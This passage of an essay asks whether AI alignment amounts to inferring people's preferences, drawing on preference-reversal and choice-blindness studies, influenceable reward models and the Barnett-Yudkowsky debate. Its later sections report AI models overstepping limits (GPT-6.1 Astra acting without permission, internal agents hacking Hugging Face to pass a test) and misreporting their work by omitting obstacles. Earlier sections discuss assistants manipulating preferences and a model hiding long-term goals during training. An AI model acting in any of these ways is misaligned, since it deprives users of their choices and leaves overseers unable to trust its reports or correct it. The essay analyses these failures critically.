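Both bets are worth a little under $4 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A student with a settled ranking should ask more for the bet he chose. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

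In another experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet. In a third, 14 students received long individual instructions and played for real money. Reversals became less common but did not disappear:

| Experiment | Choices that favoured the safe bet | Prices that favoured the safe bet | Long shot priced higher after a student chose the safe bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 12% | 83% |
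| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 53% | 39% | 51% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 57% | 30% | 56% |

Carelessness does not explain these results. In the first experiment, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 43% of cases, and made the opposite mismatch in only 3%. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random errors could not produce this pattern if choices and prices came from the same ranking. Indifference does not explain the results either, since students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same researchers' replication in Las Vegas, found reversals even for bets that lose money on average.

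Their explanation is that people use a different method for each task. People set a price by starting from the prize and lowering it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but they don't lower it enough. They choose by comparing the two bets directly. The experiment with buying prices supports this, because the size of the possible losses affected only choices and the size of the prizes affected only prices.

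A sceptic could reply that each student had already formed a ranking and that naming a price is a bad way to measure it. The data are consistent with this, but we cannot tell from them which method measures the true ranking. Because Lichtenstein and Slovic made the bets in each pair almost equal in value, their results do not suggest that people lack settled preferences when one option is much better. For example, the laptop buyer would dislike the noisy fan however we asked.

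### Explaining a choice that nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it.

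Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 photograph swaps, and at most 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected photograph, such as liking dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

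Detection rates vary widely in later studies. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, participants noticed 17% of swaps at once, but three-quarters of participants had reported at least one by the end. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 41% of the manipulations. Detection also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the rate was 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents immediately noticed about 10% of swaps, while younger children in a test with toys noticed about half.

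Some participants may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people's pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported it, which suggests that they hesitated to speak up. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. But reluctance is probably not the whole explanation, because Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still miss false feedback when told to look for it.

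Choice blindness is weaker evidence for unformed preferences than preference reversals, because a participant may have clearly preferred one face and then forgotten which one. But the experiment does show that people can invent reasons after the fact without realising it. If an assistant asks a buyer why she picked a laptop and generalises from her answer, it may learn a preference she never had.

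### Asking can create the answer

No system, however capable, can detect a preference that does not exist yet. A perfect model of a student in the 1971 experiment would predict that he will choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Both predictions would be correct, but they would not show which bet he prefers overall, because he may have no overall preference until he decides.

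This favours the weak claim, though not for the reason its defenders usually give. The laptop buyer has to tell the assistant about fan noise because only she knows what she prefers. She has not yet formed a preference about screen size, so she has to decide on one before anyone can know it.

However, such cases do not involve a fixed gap that communication can close. If asking helps to form the preference, the question partly shapes the answer. An assistant that asked the students in the first experiment to choose would record a preference for the safe bet 51% of the time, compared with 12% if it asked for prices. If the assistant earned a commission on long shots, it could ask for prices and then truthfully claim to have followed each student's stated preference.

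The information-theoretic limit also changes, because the data-processing inequality applies only when information flows one way, from the preference to the system's output. Here the system's questions and suggestions shape the preference. The assistant could achieve a perfect match by persuading her to want what it was going to recommend anyway.

### When a system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. Its reward function depends on a variable θ, which represents the person's current preferences and which the system's actions can change. The same event can therefore receive different scores at different times.

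For example, suppose a diner values a quiet evening at 8 points and a lively one at 2. After two lively evenings her taste would change, and she would then value a lively evening at 10 points and a quiet one at 3. An assistant has to plan ten evenings for her:

| Plan | Scored by her original taste | Scored by her taste on each evening | Scored by the taste that lively evenings would give her |
|---|---|---|---|
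| Ten quiet evenings | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Ten lively evenings | 20 | 84 | 100 |

An assistant that maximised the diner's enjoyment evening by evening would change her taste to gain four points, even though she would have thought the plan terrible when she made the request. The arithmetic does not show which column the assistant should use. Carroll and colleagues find that existing alignment methods can reward this kind of questionable influence.

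Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise that analysis in *Constructive Alignment*. Methods that learn from a person's demonstrations favour her early preferences, training on her ratings favours the judgements she makes after using the system, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her now. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, which permits a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might have. If doing nothing leaves the diner going to quiet restaurants by herself, this rule forbids the lively plan. Kanwal and Tran object that such a strict rule would often require the system to do nothing.

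They propose to limit a system's influence instead of banning it, since they consider influence natural and unavoidable. As evidence of its extent, they cite research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. That is a change in what people select, which need not be a change in what they want. Their limit on influence compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

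Σ d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

d measures how far the person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy differ from those under the baseline. The sum of d over time must stay within a budget B, and the change in any single step has its own limit. The system must not set her immediate wants against her longer-term values or make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it must keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. She must also endorse the result when she looks back on it.

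These constraints can conflict. The diner would endorse ten lively evenings afterwards because they would have changed her taste, so only a tight enough budget for influence would rule them out. That budget depends on the baseline. If her friends would have taken her to lively places anyway, the assistant has changed very little. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, and they accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They say their framework makes all these normative choices explicit but does not settle them.

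In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. On their account, a person evaluates options by separate values, such as comfort and cost, then weighs those values against each other where she can before acting. A preference results from this process, so it may not carry over to a new situation unless a system also understands the reasons behind it.

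Sometimes a person weighs two options and still has no preference between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. A system that assigned each option a number would have to impose a ranking she does not hold.

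Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with society's ideal of a good assistant. This assistant would admit when it is unsure of a user's preferences, help her make hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and let her values develop without manipulating them. This avoids the question of which of the diner's tastes is the real one, but the assistant would still have to talk with each user to learn what she wants and to help her through hard choices.

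### What would she want on reflection?

A defender of inference can answer that even if the buyer has no view about screen size today, there may still be a fact about what she would want if she knew more and thought it over. Similarly, in ideal-adviser theories in ethics, a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want for her as she actually is.

A system could apply this idea to the buyer in four steps:

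1. Build a model of what she believes and values, and of how she makes decisions.
2. Correct the model's factual mistakes and add relevant experience, such as a week of carrying each laptop on the train.
3. Let the modelled buyer think for longer and resolve any inconsistencies she notices.
4. Find out what this better-informed buyer would want for the real one, who still has the same budget and the same commute.

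In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" as the goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where people's wishes agree.

This is a serious reply to the claim. If the buyer would prefer the lighter laptop after any reasonable week of trying both, a capable system might work that out before she had a preference. Better inference would then help even with unformed preferences, where the strong claim seemed most secure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution when people's preferences change because they learn something or think harder.

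### Where reflection can lead

Reflection may lead a person to different conclusions depending on which arguments they meet and in what order. Vinding, in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that a little extra knowledge can reverse someone's view of a moral question. He reports that a modest number of new arguments moved him from classical utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on conflicts within a person, suggests that human reflection has many possible stopping points, perhaps infinitely many.

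Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews show this on a small scale. They explained the inconsistency to 11 of the students who had played for real money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing how they could lose points by trading on their own prices. Two refused to change anything.

A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available records one of these conversations. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but valued it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein proposed selling him the long shot for 550 points, exchanging it for the safe bet he liked better, and buying that back for 401. These trades would leave him 149 points poorer and with neither bet. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent. He could fix them by pricing the long shot below 400 or by starting to choose it, but he felt that neither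 would be true to what he thought. A system that extrapolated his wishes would have to pick one of these changes for him.

A system could deal with this by simulating many routes of reflection and acting only where they agree, much as Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. The assistant could order the lighter laptop if nearly every route led the buyer to it, but it would have to leave the decision to her if 60% led there and 40% led to the larger screen. Extrapolation would reduce the questions she has to answer, but she would still have to decide those on which her reflection could go either way.

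Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. A designer must specify how much information the idealised buyer receives, how long she thinks, and which of her habits are mistakes. These are normative assumptions, like the ones Armstrong and Mindermann showed a system needs to interpret behaviour. People could choose the method of extrapolation themselves, but *The self-unalignment problem* points out that their wishes about how to reflect can conflict too, so the same difficulty recurs. The essay considers extrapolated volition a good aim, but still far from anything an engineer could turn into a training objective.

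Vinding goes further and doubts that there is anything to idealise. He argues that calling extrapolated preferences an idealisation is like calling human DNA an idealisation of our ancestors' DNA. He thinks preferences develop in response to whatever a person happens to encounter. This is persuasive for remote moral questions but less so for the laptop, because a week on the train might lead the buyer to the same answer almost whatever else they encountered.

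A person may also have conflicting goals from the start. *The self-unalignment problem* describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, and a procedure that turns those goals into actions. If a system follows only the actions, it can harm some of the parts. For example, a user asks for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant makes her care less about her friends, family and hobbies.

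Looking past the request and acting on the parts of a preference the user has not yet formed can be worse. In the essay's other example, a user asks for a nice holiday destination for himself and his partner. The assistant simulates years of his inner dialogue and concludes that he stays in the relationship only because he fears being alone, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight that will end the relationship. Even if its account of him is right, the assistant treated a conclusion he might reach as one he had already reached, and left him no chance to reject it.

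An ordinary adviser makes a suggestion and lets the other person decide. An assistant that used its extrapolation this way might tell the laptop buyer that commuters who try both machines usually prefer the lighter one. That would reduce the risk of acting on a bad extrapolation, but it would also be a form of elicitation, and the suggestion could influence what she comes to want.

### New options, new preferences

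Even a person who had settled all her current preferences would not yet have the ones she will need later. Vinding asks how well anyone could predict from your brain today what you will want for dinner in twenty years, when the dishes contain ingredients that nobody has invented yet. He argues that no brain holds enough information to rank more than a tiny fraction of the situations a person may face. Our ancestors ten million years ago had no preferences about colonising space, and he thinks our current preferences give about as little guidance on states of consciousness we cannot yet imagine.

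Better information would not settle all of these cases in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to learn to appreciate it. Someone who has learned to love opera was not mistaken when it bored her. An assistant that knew her perfectly beforehand might have predicted the change, but it would still have had to decide which of her tastes to serve, and when.

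This is the most literal sense in which the problem could be permanent, because new experiences and options will keep producing new preferences. That doesn't make the problem hopeless. Vinding's argument rules out precise guidance for the distant future, but an assistant choosing tonight's dinner only needs to know what the diner wants tonight. If it stays in touch with her, it can learn many of her new preferences as they form, by watching her or asking. More capable systems may also create more preferences to learn, by inventing things that nobody has yet had a reason to want or refuse.

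## If every preference could be inferred, would alignment be solved?

If an assistant could infer every preference perfectly, it would know what a buyer wants, but that would not settle what it tries to do or what it may do without her permission. It would never recommend a noisy laptop by mistake to a buyer who wants a quiet one, but it might do so deliberately if its training had left it pursuing the shop's profit instead of her satisfaction. And if it spent her money on the right laptop without asking, she could reasonably complain that the decision was hers.

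### Knowing and caring

People argued about motivation long before language models existed. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the device shares all the user's standards for judging outcomes, and that a full description of those standards would be very long.

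The pump understands nothing, but Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2013 that making a device more intelligent would not be enough to make it safe. A very capable system could know exactly what its programmers meant without their intentions having any influence on its goals. The programmers have to write its objective before any system exists that understands them well, and their mistakes would still determine its goals after it became intelligent enough to recognise those mistakes. They could instruct it to adopt better values later, but they would have to code that instruction too, and could get it wrong in the same way.

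As Matthew Barnett points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger feared that the system would pursue its objective literally, whatever the programmers had intended by it, not that it would disobey.

### Barnett's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Barnett accepts that a system can understand human values without caring about them, and he says repeatedly that MIRI never expected AI to lack this understanding. His argument is about a different task, producing an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. MIRI called this value identification or value specification, and its researchers had said it would be difficult. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that it would not be easy to extract preferences safely from a model of a human.

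GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett therefore expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function that specifies human values. The model would have to answer honestly as well as understand human values, because a system that merely understood them could lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that MIRI thought both specifying values and getting a system to care about them would be hard, that specifying them now looks easier, and that MIRI should therefore be somewhat more optimistic. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

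In the discussion below Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argues that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's goals, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there. He compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them, though they were never the obstacle to building one. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same point.

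The two were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky denied having believed something that Barnett had not accused him of believing. People could use Barnett's function to learn which outcomes are good, but not how to make a system pursue them. Another participant summarized the two views in caricature, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. In it, Yudkowsky thinks human values are such a small target that no system will come to care about them by chance, while Barnett thinks a short instruction, "ask GPT what's good", now points to the target, which leaves much less to get right.

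A critic answered that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone would be slower and less well informed than the system making the call, while a language model can be part of that system and share all its knowledge. Their reply answers the comparison well, but it does not explain why the system would act on the advice.

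Bensinger did acknowledge that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. Barnett suspects they expected this skill to arrive too late to help with alignment.

### Does understanding make caring easier?

If a model already has a good concept of human values, developers may only need to aim its training at that concept, which sounds easier than building the concept from nothing. The best objection in the discussion is that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to aim at, including goals nobody wants.

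Human values could become easier to describe without becoming more likely to be the goal a system ends up with. Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, and each extra bit halves a goal's chance of being the one the system ends up with. In a weak system, human values take 1,000 bits to describe and a rival goal takes 990. In a stronger system, they take 30 and 20. The rival goal is still 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. The numbers are invented and real training follows no such simple rule, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible.

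Another argument for pessimism is that evidence about the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An assistant with wrong beliefs about cooling fans will make wrong predictions about which laptops people return, and training can correct it. An assistant that wants to maximise the shop's profit can still predict just as accurately. One participant objected that this difference is not inherent, because developers can penalise bad behaviour in training just as they penalise bad predictions.

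Training responds to what a system does, so a system with an unintended long-term goal might behave well in training because that served its goal. Several motives fit the same good behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about inferring human preferences, and the same problem arises when people try to infer a machine's. The uncertainty also counts against confident pessimism. One of Barnett's defenders asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own.

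An intermediate position is that current models do care about people's preferences, but how robustly is an open question. Robust caring would have to exclude competing goals, carry over correctly to new situations, and survive when the system pursued its aims much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares think a little caring would not be enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website that supplements their 2025 book, argues that people will flourish alongside superintelligent systems only if those systems care about exactly that. Researchers can partly test how robust the caring is by checking whether models keep to their limits as they become more capable.

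### Models that exceed their limits

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did worse than its predecessor at telling users accurately what it had and had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorization, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Yet Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

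The laptop buyer's case is different because her assistant had no evidence about the fan, which she could have supplied in one sentence. Telling the system does not help if it already has the limit in its instructions and crosses it anyway. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes Astra's failures as exceeding limits set by users, which would put them in this category. Going ahead without permission is a broader description that also covers cases where nobody stated a limit and the model misjudged what the user would allow. Better inference could prevent those cases.

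A simple way to tell whether a model doesn't know a limit or doesn't follow it is to state the limit and see whether the model still crosses it. Claude Code stopped overstepping when Qu and colleagues did this, so the problem in their tests was missing communication. A model that crosses a stated limit doesn't necessarily have a hostile or even a competing goal. The models that Jang and colleagues tested could usually tell which preferences to leave out of an answer, but used them anyway.

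Astra's overreach may likewise have come from training that rewarded finishing the job. The model had become less prone to giving up easily, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. The reports are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

A more serious incident resembles the story of the burning building. Mint reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, assigned to complete a cybersecurity test, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Barnett had written that he did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically on tasks like filling a cauldron, an example from a talk by Soares in which an enchanted broom floods a room because its only objective is a full cauldron. Breaking into a real company to complete a test looks like that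 kind of failure, so it counts against his prediction. Still, the same models would probably have said no if asked whether Hugging Face would want this. The judgement Barnett wanted from a value function may well have been available, but it did not control what the agents did, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky had stressed.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. A developer can therefore hold back or repair a model that oversteps, but greater capability did not bring better alignment in this case.

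None of this supports the claim that unexpressed preferences make alignment a permanent problem. If a system does not act on what it knows, telling it more will not help. A developer who solved the problem of motivation would solve it for every user at once, whereas each user has her own private preferences.

### A correct prediction is not a choice

A system that cared only about giving people what they want would still have to consider whether it may act without asking. A perfectly accurate opinion poll does not replace an election. A man who knows that his neighbour would lend him her car still has to ask before he takes it, because knowing what she would choose does not give him her permission.

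Medical ethicists have debated this difference because doctors sometimes have to treat patients who cannot decide for themselves. The usual standard is substituted judgment, under which a relative or other surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to. The moral claim is that this decision is the right one. A better predictor helps answer the question but cannot show that the moral claim is true.

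Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would infer a patient's likely wishes from the preferences of similar people. It would help surrogates, who often struggle to guess what the patient would want and may agonise over being solely responsible for the decision, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*.

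Critics objected that this would not respect the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains their view that a decision about someone's treatment should reflect her own values, not correlations with her age, race or income. The predictor might be right that a 70-year-old woman would refuse a ventilator, but it would base this on the fact that most women like her refuse one, without considering her reasons.

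Earp and colleagues answered the complaint about relying on strangers with a personalised version, a language model further trained on the patient's own data, such as her social media posts. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* sets out a deeper objection, which personalisation does not answer. However much personal data goes into a prediction, it is still an inference, not a preference that the patient formed deliberately, thought about, and authorised others to use in later decisions. This objection would hold even if the predictor were perfectly accurate.

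Defenders can reply that an unconscious patient cannot choose. The realistic alternative is a guess by her relatives, and the studies of surrogates found that such guesses are often wrong. Refusing to use a more accurate predictor would not restore her choice, and it could lead to treatment she would have rejected. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, written by the proposers of the personalised version, reviews the published criticisms and grants that some have weight, but concludes that none shows it shouldn't be developed.

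This reply is strong when the patient has left no instructions and named nobody to decide, but weaker if she appointed her daughter. In the same studies, surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than others, so a hospital that respects the appointment has to justify this by the authority the patient gave her daughter, not by the daughter's accuracy. The daughter could still consult a predictor, and perhaps should, but she would make the decision.

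The reply also does not apply to people who can answer for themselves. When the assistant predicts which laptop the buyer wants, the alternative is her own decision rather than a relative's guess, and she can state that decision in a few seconds.

### Asking when the answer is already known

The value-of-information formula implies that a system with perfect knowledge should never ask, because no answer could change what it does. Nearly every patient in the stroke study wanted the clot-dissolving drug, yet a doctor would normally still ask a patient who could reply. Doctors ask partly because there is a small chance the patient will refuse, but few people would want doctors to stop asking even if doctors could predict every refusal.

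Perhaps being asked is just another thing people want. A system that could infer every preference would then also know which decisions each person wants to make herself. It would ask about surgery but order the milk without asking. On this view, consent adds nothing beyond satisfying preferences, and a system that satisfied them perfectly would sometimes ask questions whose answers it already knew.

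The rival view is that some decisions belong to a person whether or not she cares about being asked. Suppose a patient would not mind if her surgeon went ahead without asking, but has never told anybody this. A surgeon who somehow knew this could operate if only her preferences matter, but would have to wait for her consent if the decision belongs to her. Ordinary medical practice is closer to requiring consent, though most people would accept someone acting on their inferred preferences about milk.

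Whether an assistant should ask before acting depends partly on how large and how reversible the decision is. Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time, and asking a question loses 2 points. If a mistake can be undone at a loss of 20 points, acting without asking loses 0.2 points on average, so asking isn't worth it. If a mistake is permanent and loses 1,000 points, the average loss is 10 points, so the assistant should ask. With perfect accuracy, both average losses fall to zero, and this reason for asking disappears.

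Even if an assistant could infer every preference, whether its actions can be undone would still affect who has authority over a decision. An assistant that puts the quiet laptop in the buyer's basket leaves the final decision to her, because she can take it out again. One that makes a non-refundable purchase takes the decision away from her, even if it chooses what she would have chosen. Being able to undo an action protects her only if she notices it in time and can undo it easily. Some steps that near-perfect inference would require, such as reading her private messages, can't be undone, because she cannot make the system's owner unlearn what was in them. The system would therefore need her permission before it started inferring.

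An assistant that sought approval for every step would be useless, which is one side of the trade-off Jain described. People usually deal with this by delegating. The buyer might tell her assistant to spend up to $900 on whichever laptop it thinks she would like. She has said almost nothing about her tastes, but the assistant now has authority over the whole purchase. If it spent $1,000 because it correctly predicted that she would agree, it would have satisfied her preferences but exceeded its authority. Astra's failures to ask permission can be wrong for the same reason, even when the user would have said yes.

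Asking also gives people some protection against a system that can predict what they want but isn't trying to provide it. The buyer can refuse a laptop that looks wrong even though she cannot inspect the assistant's motives. This works only if the assistant describes its plans and actions honestly. If it calls a noisy laptop silent, her approval authorises little. The inaccurate reports that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra therefore make users' consent less meaningful, as well as giving them less reason to trust the model.

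### Can the claim rest on authority?

A model that can infer a person's preference from her records or from knowledge of people in general does not need to ask her for that information, but her authority over the decision is still a reason to ask. This reason does not weaken as models improve, because predicting her consent more accurately is not the same as getting it. Authority can therefore support the claim that people will always have to communicate directly with AI systems, at least about important decisions that are properly theirs.

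But this would be a different claim from the original one, because the system has already inferred what she wants and only lacks her permission to act. The new claim is also moral, so a person who thinks that only results matter can reject it without making any mistake about information theory, and societies may set different limits for medicine, money and groceries. It doesn't support the strong claim, because better models would still leave fewer preferences unknown, even if systems needed permission before acting.

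Granting authority also usually takes much less communication than conveying preferences. A buyer with ten unusual preferences may have to answer several questions before an assistant can identify them all. If the assistant could infer them, it would need only one instruction to handle her shopping, and that instruction could cover hundreds of purchases. How much it covers depends on what she understood when she gave it. Someone who tells an assistant to "sort out my finances" probably has bills and savings in mind, not a new mortgage. As systems become able to do more things that their users did not foresee, a single broad permission will cover less of what the systems could do, and they will have to ask again.
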